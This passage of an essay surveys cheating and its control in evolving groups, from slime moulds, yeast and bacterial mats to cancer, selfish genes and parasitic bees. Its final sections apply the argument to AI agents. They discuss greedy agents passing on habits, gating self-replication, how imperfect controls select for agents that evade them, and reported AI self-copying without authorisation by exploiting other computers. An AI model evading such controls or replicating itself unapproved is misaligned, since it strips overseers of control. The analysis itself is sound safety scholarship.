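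One strain came to dominate all twelve populations with high relatedness. In all twelve with low relatedness, that strain and two others dominated. These results are too consistent to be due to chance, but they don't by themselves show that the two extra strains survived by cheating.

But when the researchers mixed each of the three winners with the five losing strains just before they gathered, none of the winners got more than its share of the spores. The winners cheated one another in some pairings, but the pattern didn't explain why two of them survived only at low relatedness. The winners tended to produce more spores when grown alone and to gather sooner, which helps explain why they beat the other five, but not why one of them did best among relatives. Saxer and colleagues suspect that the strains also compete in some unknown way while they feed.

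The two results are compatible because one experiment gave new mutants 31 rounds to arise and spread, while the other selected among existing strains that had evolved in nature, where relatedness is high. Saxer and colleagues found that low relatedness changed which strains survived, but not because of cheating, which shows why researchers need to test for cheating directly.

### Yeast clusters

Yeast can form groups by staying together or by gathering. Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells, but if it loses the gene *ACE2*, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers and grow into branching clusters called snowflake yeast. Clusters reproduce when a branch breaks off, and all the cells in that branch descend from one cell. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* points out that this single-cell bottleneck follows from the cluster's geometry and needs no adaptation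 against cheating. This supports the view that the first bodies could have had little conflict from the start.

*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues, 2023) compared snowflake yeast with an otherwise identical strain whose cells stick to any similar cells they meet. The researchers evolved 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, or about 700 generations. After every 24 hours of growth, they kept only the yeast that sank quickly in a tube. This routine favored fast cell division during growth and large groups during sinking. At the end, one isolate from each population competed with its ancestor.

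| Type of yeast | Average gain in the growth phase | Average gain in the sinking phase |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake (cells stay together) | 5.5% | 28% |
| Sticky (cells gather) | 24% | 3% (not statistically significant) |

The sticky yeast had evolved to sink 12 times as fast when grown alone, compared with only 1.3 times for the snowflakes. But this hardly helped it in competition, apparently because cells of the ancestor joined the same clumps and sank with it. The researchers measured how far cells of the same type clumped together, from 0 for a random mixture to 1 for pure groups. The sticky yeast scored 0.06 on average, and snowflake clusters score 1. Selection can improve a group trait only if the cells that produce the trait get most of the benefit.

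Clonal groups also have a disadvantage. In a model by Pentz and colleagues, a useful new mutation in snowflake yeast is confined to a few clusters and can easily be lost by chance, while in sticky yeast it spreads across many clumps. Although clonality made selection act on groups, the snowflake yeast gained less fitness overall than the sticky yeast, 7 per cent compared with 15.

Outside cells can still exploit clonal clusters. In another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, some single cells cling to snowflake clusters and sink with them. They grow faster than the snowflakes because forming clusters slows growth. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, kept the two types together for 15 daily transfers and diluted some cultures before the sinking phase. The single cells' share fell faster in the more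 dilute cultures, where they met fewer clusters. The experiment covered only about 60 generations, so its long-run estimates of how many single cells would remain are projections.

In all these yeast experiments, the researchers keep whatever sinks, which favors clusters. *ACE2* mutants may sometimes spread without this selection. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* reports that snowflake yeast outcompeted single cells in ordinary cycles of growth and dilution when both had a mutation in *CLN3*, a gene that helps start cell division. Cells might therefore have first formed groups as a side effect of some other change.

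### Cheaters that found the next group

Paul Rainey, Benjamin Kerr, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues found a use for cheaters in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. When these bacteria grow in a still tube of broth, the oxygen runs out everywhere except near the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders produce a glue that holds daughter cells together, and they form a floating mat with access to oxygen. Cheaters, which are mutants that make no glue, then arise in the mat. They grow faster and still benefit from the mat, but as they multiply, it weakens and sinks.

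A mat cannot spread to a new tube by itself, but the cells without glue can swim. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, turned this into a life cycle:

1. One wrinkly spreader founds a mat, which has to stay afloat for six days and produce some cheaters.
2. The researchers move only the cheaters to a new tube.
3. Within three days, the cheaters have to produce new wrinkly spreaders by mutation.
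4. A single colony of the most common wrinkly type founds the next mat.

In a first attempt with 120 lines, every line died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats did not produce cheaters in time. The researchers then divided 120 lines into 15 sets of eight and replaced each line that died with a copy of a surviving line from the same set. This created selection between lines, and all 15 sets lasted for ten generations. In a second treatment with the same design, the researchers moved only wrinkly spreaders at step 2 and discarded the cheaters.

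In both treatments, the lines improved at founding new mats in competition with a reference strain. Where the researchers discarded the cheaters, mats came to contain more cells, which was enough to explain the improvement. These mats also produced cheaters later and less often than their ancestors did, a hint that they had begun to evolve a way to suppress cheaters. Where cheaters founded the next generation, mats came to contain fewer cells, and the lines improved because they switched more reliably between the two cell types.

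In the most successful line, a mutation had damaged *mutS*, a gene for DNA repair. As a result, the cells often gained or lost a DNA letter in a repetitive stretch of another gene, which turned glue production off and on again. A high mutation rate usually harms a cell, but here it gave the line a crude form of development.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues described this as a "decoupling" of line fitness from cell fitness. Three of them later co-wrote *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), whose full title refers to the limits of that metaphor. The word can mislead because the experiment measured a cell's fitness by the size of its mat after six days. Over several life cycles, however, a cell has descendants only if its line survives, so whatever benefits the line also benefits the cell.

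In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) continued with the winning line for ten more generations and compared it with a version in which they had disabled the switch by repairing *mutS*. Each version evolved in 48 ordinary tubes and in 48 wider ones, where mats collapsed more often. Lines with the switch died out much less often. Among the lines without the switch in wide tubes, one acquired a mutation in another repair gene, *mutL*, in the second generation. The mutation restored fast switching, and every line that survived to the end of that treatment descended from the line that acquired it. Without that mutation, all the lines in that treatment would have died out by the third generation.

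Lines with the switch gradually became less fit in the ordinary tubes. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that this happened because so few lines died. When a line dies, a copy of another replaces it. Without such replacements, selection acts only within each line. Even a well-adapted group can therefore deteriorate if it no longer has to compete with others.

The mat-weakening cells stopped being cheaters in the usual sense once mats could reproduce only through them. A cell that multiplied in the mat but could not produce a new one left no descendants. But this worked largely because the researchers decided which cells moved on, started every mat from a single colony and copied the surviving lines. Doulcier and colleagues argue that similar conditions could arise in nature, for example in a pond where mats grow around separate reeds and cells from one mat recolonise a reed whose mat has sunk.

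### Digital organisms

Software gives researchers even more control over how groups form. In Avida, small programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for space and processing time. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (2014), Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues used Avida to set selection within groups against selection between groups.

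The simulated world contained 400 groups of up to 25 programs. Each program could earn a reward for one of five logic tasks. The simplest tasks doubled a program's speed and the hardest quadrupled it, so within a group, programs that did the hardest tasks could copy themselves fastest. But at regular intervals, groups competed in tournaments of five, and a copy of the group that performed the most kinds of task replaced another group.

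With selection only within groups, groups performed an average of 0.77 kinds of task across 30 runs. With selection both within and between groups, they performed 4.51, about as many as with selection between groups alone (4.46). The conflict in this version was mild because every task brought some reward. When the researchers made every task slow the program down, selection within groups did more damage, and the average with both kinds of selection fell to 3.66.

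The researchers also varied how many offspring moved to other groups and how many programs founded a new group:

| Offspring that move to another group | Kinds of task | Programs that found a new group | Kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.51 | 1 | 3.02 |
| 5% | 2.99 | 3 | 4.24 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 5 | 4.43 |
| 20% | 2.05 | 25 | 4.51 |

Even a little migration did a lot of harm, as kinship theory predicts. The effect of founding size is not clear evidence against single-cell founding, because the groups here needed variety. A single founder cannot carry several specialised lineages into a new group, so its descendants have to divide the tasks among themselves. It may also be a poor founder by chance. In treatments where both single-lineage and multi-lineage groups evolved, the single-lineage groups performed slightly more kinds of task.

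Groups with several lineages faced the problem of an egalitarian transition, since the lineage with the most highly rewarded task could crowd out the rest. These groups evolved a form of restraint in which programs with higher rewards also used more processing time on each copy, so the lineages reproduced at similar rates. Nothing inside the groups enforced this balance, and when the researchers removed competition between groups, more than 85 per cent of the programs evolved away from it.

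Avida's programmers defined the groups, ran the tournaments and copied each winning group as a whole. The study therefore shows how programs respond to strong selection between groups, but not how such selection could arise.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) tested one of the rival explanations of the germline in a related system. Digital bodies of up to 25 cells grew from one cell and needed resources to reproduce. Most tasks that earned resources could damage the code of the cell that did them. A cell could also run an instruction that barred it and its descendants from founding a new body.

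At an intermediate level of damage, about 72 per cent of cells evolved to stop themselves from reproducing, and these cells did 99 per cent of the damaging work. Few cells did so when the work was harmless or so destructive that cells avoided it. This soma evolved even though there were no cheaters to suppress. Typically, some cells first took on most of the damaging work while they could still reproduce, and only later lost that ability.

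The researchers then added cheaters by disabling some cells' instruction for giving up reproduction. These cells did the damaging work and could still found new bodies, so they spread at first. But they passed on damaged code and eventually died out. The system made this outcome more likely, because every body grew from a single cell and stopped at 25 cells, which left cheaters little time to multiply. It also supplied the instruction ready-made, so only the timing of its use had to evolve.

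DISHTINY, a platform by Matthew Moreno and Charles Ofria, leaves more of the group structure to evolution. In their 2019 paper *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality*, digital cells could form groups, and those groups could join into larger ones. Cells evolved to share resources with their group, give new groups a starting supply, and destroy themselves in response to mutations. But the platform rewarded cells for coordinating, and in that study, evolution only adjusted the settings of strategies the researchers had written by hand.

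## Natural cases where the controls fail

In most of the laboratory experiments, researchers decided which groups could reproduce. In nature, controls on cheating have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, yet some cheaters still evade them. Biologists can learn what a control does by studying cases where it fails, much as geneticists learn what a gene does from people who lack it.

### What a cancer cell has to overcome

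Cancer is natural selection among the cells of one body. Mutants that divide faster or survive longer leave more descendants, in which further mutations arise. One mutation is rarely enough to cause cancer, because the body has several defences. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro et al., 2025) cites estimates of one to ten key mutations for human cancers and about four for dog cancers.

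Some defences limit how often a cell can divide. Healthy cells usually stop dividing when their neighbours crowd them, and the cells of naked mole-rats are especially sensitive to crowding. Many cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because telomeres, the protective caps on their chromosomes, shorten with each division. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild the caps, but rodents heavier than 10 kilograms suppress it in their body cells. Most human cancers have to switch telomerase back on to keep growing.

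Cells can also kill themselves. If a cell's DNA is damaged, the protein made by the gene *TP53* can stop the cell from dividing or trigger its death. Elephants have about 20 copies of this gene, and according to *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies*, the extra copies make potentially cancerous cells more likely to die.

The immune system attacks cancer cells from outside. Most cells display fragments of their own proteins on surface molecules called MHC class I, and immune cells kill those that display unfamiliar fragments. A mutation that disables a cancer cell's internal controls doesn't affect the immune cells, because they have their own DNA. But immune cells have to recognise a cancer cell to kill it, and the cancer cell can evade them by displaying fewer fragments.

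### Cancer and body size

A human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long. If every cell had the same risk of turning cancerous each year, a human would face 30,000 times a mouse's risk, but the actual risks are not very different. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed this out in the 1970s, and biologists call it Peto's paradox. The risks are probably similar because large, long-lived animals have evolved better defences. Within a species, where all members have much the same defences, the risk increases with size. Tall people get more cancer than short people, and large dogs get more than small dogs.

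In *Cancer risk across mammals* (2021), Vincze, Colchero and colleagues tested the paradox with records of 110,148 zoo mammals from 191 species, including post-mortem findings for 11,840 of them. The share of deaths involving cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57 per cent in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. Body mass explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. The estimated risk fell by about 3 per cent with each doubling of body mass, a decline that could easily be due to chance.

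Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*. Across 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, they found more malignant tumours in larger species. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), which draws on 16,049 post-mortem examinations, also found that malignant tumours increased with body mass, but only after adjusting for gestation length.

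*Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) replied that Peto's puzzle was always why cancer increases so much less with body size than the number of cells implies, not why it doesn't increase at all. This is right, and Butler and colleagues' own analysis points to better defences in large animals. It suggests that Asian elephants get malignant tumours about as often as expected for an animal a tenth of their size. That estimate is uncertain, though. It depends on how fast body size evolved in the elephant's lineage, and the measure of that speed treats rapid shrinking the same as rapid growth. Published rates of malignant tumours in Asian elephants also range from 0.4 to 14.6 per cent.

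Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several of the datasets and consider the paradox unresolved. They found that larger mammals had slightly more malignant tumours but were slightly less likely to die of cancer. For many species, researchers had examined so few animals that they could have found no cases even if the true rate was 10 per cent. Dujon and colleagues still expect better data to show that large species get less cancer than would be expected from their cell numbers. One reason to agree is that the number of mutations in body cells varies only about threefold among mammals whose body mass varies 40,000-fold, a finding cited in *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*.

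If large species do have better defences against cancer, then selection between bodies adjusts the strength of the controls to the risk. This selection weakens with age, because a tumour that appears after an animal has stopped breeding has little or no effect on how many offspring it leaves.

### Tumours that outlive their hosts

Most tumours die with their host, but a few outlive it by spreading to other animals as living cells. *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams* reports one such lineage in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least ten in bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. The tumour cells descend from the animal where the lineage began, so their DNA does not match their current host's.

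To spread, transmissible cancers must get into another animal and survive its immune system. The dog tumour spreads during mating, and the Tasmanian devil tumours spread when devils bite each other. Bivalve cancer cells travel through seawater, and other bivalves probably take them in while filter-feeding, according to *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms*.

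The immune system usually rejects cells from another animal. The older devil tumour, which arose around 1986, partly evades rejection by displaying little MHC class I. *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* reports that this tumour has spread over more than 90 per cent of Tasmania, and devil populations have fallen by up to 80 per cent. The second tumour, which arose around 2011, still displays MHC class I, and biologists don't know how it gets past the immune system. Tasmanian devils are genetically very similar, which may have helped the tumours at first by making their cells look less foreign.

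A tumour that can outlive its host can accumulate adaptations, so *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) treats transmissible tumours as evolving populations in their own right. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* describes how the dog tumour, which is thousands of years old, took up a large piece of DNA from another cell. Devils begin life as a single cell, but *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* reports that their tumours can pass to another devil as a mixture of genetically different cells.

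Only about a dozen lineages of transmissible cancer are known, though many animals get cancer. The two barriers to spreading must therefore be hard to pass, and they prevent nearly all cancers from improving over many generations.

### Selection inside the testis

A mutant cell in the germline doesn't need to escape this way, because a mutation that helps a sperm-producing stem cell multiply ends up in more sperm.

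Qin, Calabrese and colleagues (2007), in *The Molecular Anatomy of Spontaneous Germline Mutations in Human Testes*, looked for such a mutation in four testes from two men. The mutation causes Apert syndrome, in which bones of the skull and fingers fuse, and it occurs 100 to 1,000 times as often as ordinary mutation rates predict. The researchers cut each testis into several hundred pieces and measured how common the mutation was in each. It was over 1,000 times as common in a few small spots as elsewhere, as expected if single mutant stem cells had multiplied there. If this position in the DNA were simply prone to copying errors, the mutation should have been spread fairly evenly through the testis.

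Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, searched much more widely, in 81 sperm samples from men aged 24 to 75. They compared mutations that change a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged and so should not affect how fast a cell multiplies. They found an excess of protein-changing mutations, which is a sign of selection, in 40 genes. Seplyarskiy, Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *Hotspots of human mutation point to clonal expansions in spermatogonia*, found further signs of selection by comparing children's DNA with their parents' and looking for new mutations that recur unusually often.

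Many of these mutations harm the children who inherit them. The table shows the share of sperm with a mutation that probably causes disease. The expected values are what Neville and colleagues' model predicts without selection.

| Man's age | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.73% | 2.0% |
| 70 | 1.6% | 4.5% |

Known mutations under selection accounted for about a third of the disease-causing mutations in this study. In *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk* (2026), Neville, Neuser and colleagues studied the sperm of 127 fathers of children with developmental disorders and found a share of only about 18 per cent. Age may explain part of the difference, because mutations under selection become more common with age and the men in the 2025 exome samples averaged 53 years. In the 2026 study, these mutations were present in an estimated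 0.35 per cent of sperm at age 30 and 2.0 per cent at age 60. Not every affected sperm would lead to an affected child, since some of these mutations may prevent fertilisation or end the pregnancy.

Setting the germline aside early does not prevent this competition, but other features limit the damage. Mutations build up about eight times more slowly in sperm than in blood, and the narrow tubes where sperm form may stop mutant clones from spreading far.

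Selection among people then removes many of the mutations. Neville and colleagues examined 31 genes in which disabling mutations were unusually common in sperm. In 27 of them, such mutations were rarer than expected in the general population. In the other four, they were more common than expected, apparently because the testis produces them faster than selection among people removes them.

### The *t* haplotype of house mice

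Ågren and colleagues consider it practically impossible to make meiosis completely fair. One of the best-studied exceptions to fairness is the *t* haplotype, a block of DNA that covers about a third of chromosome 17 in some house mice. A male with one *t* copy and one normal copy typically passes *t* to 90 per cent or more of his offspring, while a female with the same combination passes it to half of hers.

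The *t* haplotype works through a form of poison and antidote. Several of its genes make products that reach all of the male's developing sperm and disrupt the signals that control swimming. Another makes a protein that counteracts the disruption, but it stays in the sperm that carry *t*. The other sperm swim badly and rarely fertilise an egg. Parts of the haplotype are reversed compared with the normal chromosome, so recombination rarely separates the poison genes from the antidote gene.

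Without recombination, harmful mutations have also built up in the block. Many *t* haplotypes carry a mutation that kills embryos with two copies. When two carriers of the same such haplotype mate, and *t* is in 95 per cent of the successful sperm and half the eggs, 47.5 per cent of their embryos die (0.95 × 0.5). Males with two *t* haplotypes that carry different lethal mutations can survive, but they are sterile.

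Even so, if only the death of embryos with two copies held *t* back, it would spread until about 77 per cent of adults carried it, but carriers usually make up well under half of wild mice. Genetic background affects how strongly *t* biases transmission in some laboratory crosses, but biologists know of no suppressor gene that has spread through wild mice and restored equal transmission.

Competition between males seems to help hold *t* back. In *Detrimental effects of an autosomal selfish genetic element on sperm competitiveness in house mice*, Sutter and Lindholm (2015) mated females with both a carrier and a normal male. The carriers sired only 11 per cent of the embryos, whichever male mated first. If every female mated with two males, a carrier would have only about 22 per cent of a normal male's success. A rare *t* would then reach about 0.21 offspring through males for every 0.5 that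 an ordinary gene reaches, and it would die out. If females always mated with one male, this disadvantage would disappear. How common *t* becomes therefore depends partly on the females' mating habits, even though these don't make meiosis fairer.

### Selfish mitochondria in yeast and worms

Baker's yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, so unrelated mitochondrial lineages meet in the same cell. Some mutant yeast mitochondria have lost nearly all their genes and kept little more than the DNA sequences where copying starts. When yeast with the most aggressive of these mutants mates with normal yeast, the mutants take over in more than 95 per cent of the offspring. These offspring can't use oxygen to obtain energy, so they form small colonies on sugar and don't grow at all on foods such as glycerol, which yeast can't use without oxygen.

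*Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast* (Harrison, MacLean and colleagues, 2014) compared sexual and asexual yeast populations. Defective mitochondria quickly invaded the sexual populations but not the asexual ones. Without sex, defective mitochondria can't move into healthy cell lines, so they decline along with the cells they damage.

Selfish mitochondria also occur in species that inherit mitochondria from only one parent. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a mutant mitochondrial genome called *uaDf5* is missing about 3,100 letters of DNA, including several genes. It typically makes up about 60 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in worms that carry it, although these worms become less common when they compete with normal ones.

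*Homeostatic Responses Regulate Selfish Mitochondrial Genome Dynamics in C. elegans* (Gitschlag, Kirby and colleagues, 2016) found that mutant copies of the mitochondrial genome add to the normal copies instead of replacing them. The cell apparently regulates the number of normal copies but fails to limit the mutants. Its response to mitochondrial stress also protects the mutants from the process that destroys faulty mitochondria. When the researchers disabled this response, the mutants' share fell.

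### Worker bees that take over other colonies

Ordinary honeybee workers can have only sons. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the southern tip of Africa, can produce daughters without mating, and these daughters are almost genetically identical to their mother. In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees to northern South Africa, where another subspecies lives. Some Cape workers entered the local colonies and began to lay eggs.

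Martin, Beekman and colleagues found that Cape honeybee workers can lay eggs in a host colony even when it has a queen, and that these eggs often escape policing by the host workers (*Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, 2002). The eggs develop into more egg-laying workers, which do little of the colony's work. As the host workers die, the colony collapses and the parasites move on to other colonies. All the parasites descend from a single worker.

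Unlike an ordinary worker's sons, the daughters of Cape workers can lay eggs in other colonies. Mutual policing worked well when bees could recognise worker-laid eggs and the workers that laid them could not found a line of parasites.

A cheater that destroys its hosts can last only while it keeps finding new ones, and beekeepers probably helped the parasites find them by keeping many colonies close together and replacing those that died.

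### Failures that leave no trace

All the lasting cheaters can spread to new hosts or get more than a fair share of the next generation. Most also benefit from a control that fails to recognise them. For example, workers in an invaded colony still destroy eggs, but they spare many of the parasites' eggs. Recognition matters less for the *t* haplotype, because its poison does its damage before the females' mating habits can put the carrier at a disadvantage.

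Selection can repair a control only if some groups withstand the cheater better than others and pass on what helped them. A honeybee colony that collapses before it produces new queens or males passes nothing on. Devils have lived with their older tumour for only about 40 years. *Atlantic to Pacific* describes a severe outbreak of transmissible cancer among clams in Puget Sound, on the US west coast, which began with cancer cells from the east coast. The outbreak may let biologists see whether the clams evolve resistance.

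The known failures are a biased sample because the groups that conflict destroyed are missing, as they are from the comparative studies of living species. In Hammerschmidt and colleagues' first experiment with bacterial mats, every line died out, and the researchers could count these losses because they had set up the tubes. The same extinctions in a pond a billion years ago would have left no trace. A meiotic driver can also become undetectable by spreading through a whole species. Once every member has two copies, there is no rival version left to compare it with, so its unfair transmission no longer shows.

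## The argument over whether AI agents meet the conditions

The cheaters that last in nature, from the *t* haplotype to the Cape honeybee, spread by leaving more copies of themselves, and biological controls work by taking that advantage away. A feature of an AI system is a real counterpart of such a control if it meets three conditions:

1. The agents differ in some way that their successors take over.
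2. Some of these differences bring an agent more successors but lower the output of its group.
3. The feature removes that advantage by the same route as the biological control.

The first two conditions resemble the usual definition of natural selection, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, take from the biologist Richard Lewontin. It requires that individuals vary, that some variants leave more offspring than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. But the definition doesn't include any condition about groups, so a herd in which fast deer replace slow ones meets it even if no deer cheats.

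### A team of identical instances

Suppose a firm runs many teams of ten instances, all with the same weights. Each instance normally scores 10 points for its part of a project. One instance writes in its notes that it should reserve the shared computing time before the others do. Reserving it first raises that instance's score by 3 and lowers each of the other nine scores by 1, so the team's total falls from 100 to 94.

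If the firm deletes all notes at the end of the project, the habit disappears. The firm has lost some output, but it has no cheater in the biological sense, because no successor inherits the habit.

Now suppose the firm hands the notes of each team's highest-scoring instance to the next team. The greedy instance outscores the rest of its team, so all ten instances in the next team read its notes. Each of them gains 3 points and loses 9, and the team's total drops to 40.

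Identical weights do not prevent this, because the relatedness that matters is at the inherited difference that causes the behaviour. Here that difference is in the notes, much as it would be in a new mutation in a body. Starting each new team from a single set of notes does not help either, because such a bottleneck holds back cheaters only if groups of cheaters then leave fewer descendants than other groups. The firm would have to compare whole teams and copy notes only from those with the highest totals, so that a team scoring 40 would lose to one scoring 100.

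Deleting the notes is closer to having a separate germline. It works without comparing teams, because any advantage an instance gains over its teammates ends with the project.

### Two sources of conflict

Suppose two instances of the same model negotiate a sale. The seller would accept anything above $80 and the buyer would pay up to $100, leaving $20 to divide. Two cells of a clone would gain nothing by haggling over a resource. Their *r* is 1, and any amount that moves from one to the other brings a benefit equal to its cost, so *rB* − *C* is zero however they divide it. But the two agents have instructions to get the best price for their own clients, and every dollar one client gains comes from the other.

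This conflict would be just as strong if nobody copied either agent again, because it comes from the different goals that people have given the agents. The greedy notes, by contrast, spread because the firm copied them. Kinship, bottlenecks, a separate germline and fair meiosis all affect which variants leave descendants, so they can deal directly with something like the greedy notes, but they cannot make a buyer and a seller want the same price. Biologists rarely need to separate these two sources of conflict, because past selection, not a client's instructions, shaped what a cell or a bee does.

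In a market, the two sources can combine. If buyers switch to whichever agent gets the lowest prices, developers will make more agents like it, even if it gets those prices by deceiving sellers. The first two conditions then hold, with everyone who trades in the market as the group. If the marketplace cancels deals won by deception and buyers therefore stop choosing deceptive agents, the cancellations are a real counterpart of policing. If an agent deceives only because its client told it to, the same rule works more like contract law, giving the client a reason to change the instructions whether or not anyone copies the agent.

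Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a case with neither source of conflict, in which software copies of human brains work alongside copies of themselves. If the copies care about the same outcomes and not about which of them survives, a copy can accept deletion when that serves their shared values. A group of such copies could add workers for a busy period and delete them afterwards, so it would tend to outcompete groups whose members resist deletion. The deleted copies resemble the cells of the soma, which also leave no descendants of their own.

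Identical agents can still have the same goal in words but want different outcomes, as when two copies each care most about their own survival, or two agents are each told to get the best price for "your client". Shulman also warned that a group with very good internal coordination could be more dangerous to everyone else, because it might be better able to override human values.

### Breeders and ecosystems

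Agents that copy and modify themselves come closest to the biological case. In an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Szathmáry and two co-authors, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, examine when such agents would start to evolve beyond human control. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

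Breeder scenarios already exist. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder, which improves the instructions for a language model by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite themselves. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model produce a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. An agent's scores largely determine whether it has descendants.

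The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the first condition but not the second. Each agent takes the tests alone, so none can gain by lowering the others' output. An agent could still exploit a flaw in the tests, but that would harm the developers, not a group of agents. Self-modification therefore does not by itself produce cheaters.

The main evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from digital worlds such as Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody set them a task. Parasites evolved that lacked some of the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Their hosts evolved resistance, and further parasites then exploited the first ones. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheaters invaded them.

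Müller and colleagues argue that AI could slide from the first scenario into the second. Breeders usually select cattle and maize for traits that do not help them escape, such as more milk or larger cobs. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help an agent deceive people and escape their control. Agents could also evolve much faster than organisms, because they can pass on what they have learned and borrow working code from others without waiting for a useful mutation.

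They mainly propose controlling replication by requiring human approval before an agent can deploy or host itself. They also want people to check where adapters (small sets of additional weights) and merged models came from, and to test models routinely for deception.

Gating the replication of AI agents is a good candidate for a real counterpart to a biological mechanism. A host that keeps out the father's mitochondria ensures that they gain nothing by multiplying quickly. A gate would likewise ensure that an agent gains no successors by copying itself, but it would block only that route. If the people who control the gate approve agents based on individual scores, they will let the greedy notes through.

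The gate may also let some unauthorized copying through. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a gate blocks 90 of every 100 attempts by ordinary agents to copy themselves, but only 50 of every 100 by an evasive variant. The variant then makes five times as many copies per attempt. If people tighten the gate to block 99 ordinary attempts but it still blocks only 50 evasive ones, the variant makes 50 times as many.

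Müller and colleagues conclude that control over reproduction has to be complete. But tighter control also leaves fewer copies in which an evasive variant could arise. If 100 unauthorised copies make 50 more, those make 25, and so on, there will be about 200 copies before the line dies out. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a good evader, the chance that any of the 200 did would be about 2 per cent. Incomplete control could therefore work for some time, provided that escaped agents make fewer than one new copy each on average and that evasive variants arise only by chance. The second assumption is doubtful for an agent that can study the controls and rewrite its own code.

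According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues still held in their April paper that no known agent could fully replicate itself. By July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) could cite experiments in *Reply to Boudry* in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They agree that this ability did not evolve, but it would allow an ecosystem scenario to begin.

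### The case that AI is domesticated

Dan Hendrycks made an earlier version of the selection argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems vary, that some get copied more than others, and that competition among companies and armed forces would favour those that deceive people and gain power. According to Boudry and Friederich, he also doubted that the circumstances in which altruism evolves, such as kinship or repeated exchange of favours, would hold for AI systems far more capable than humans.

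Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's definition of natural selection, but they consider it a marginal case. They leave open whether variation will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes, but they note that developers borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems from scratch, while lineages in nature mostly stay separate and change in small steps. Above all, people direct the process, because they can partly predict what a change will do and they choose which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility even when competition is ruthless. They agree with Hendrycks that highly capable AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision.

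Müller and colleagues replied that this assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users of a docile model may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. In July 2026, *PNAS* published Boudry's answer, a condensed version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He argues that many users with different preferences are still breeders. Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and dogs evolved in many directions. If someone breeds an AI system for a harmful purpose, he says, the harm comes from that person's intentions, not blind evolution.

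Boudry is right that selection by users differs from selection in Tierra, but domesticated creatures can still come into conflict with each other. Human Progress points out that dog breeders have strongly selected against aggression towards people, yet have bred some dogs, such as pit bulls, for aggression towards other animals. Users in a market could similarly choose agents that are loyal to their clients and ruthless towards everyone else's agents.

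Breeders can also produce cheaters without meaning to. In the *Neurospora* experiment, researchers controlled every transfer to a new tube, but cheaters still spread because they moved a sample of whatever spores were there. The firm that copied the greedy notes also had full control over reproduction. Conflict depends on whether people select in a way that rewards cheating, which they may do without noticing.

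A model by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows how a mistaken measure of success can mislead even a very efficient search. In each generation, the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals that have prepared for that state reproduce. Suppose the first state occurs 80 per cent of the time. A lineage then grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its members prepare for it. If a fraction *f* prepares for it, the expected loss in logarithmic growth per generation is

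0.8 ln(0.8 / *f*) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / (1 − *f*))

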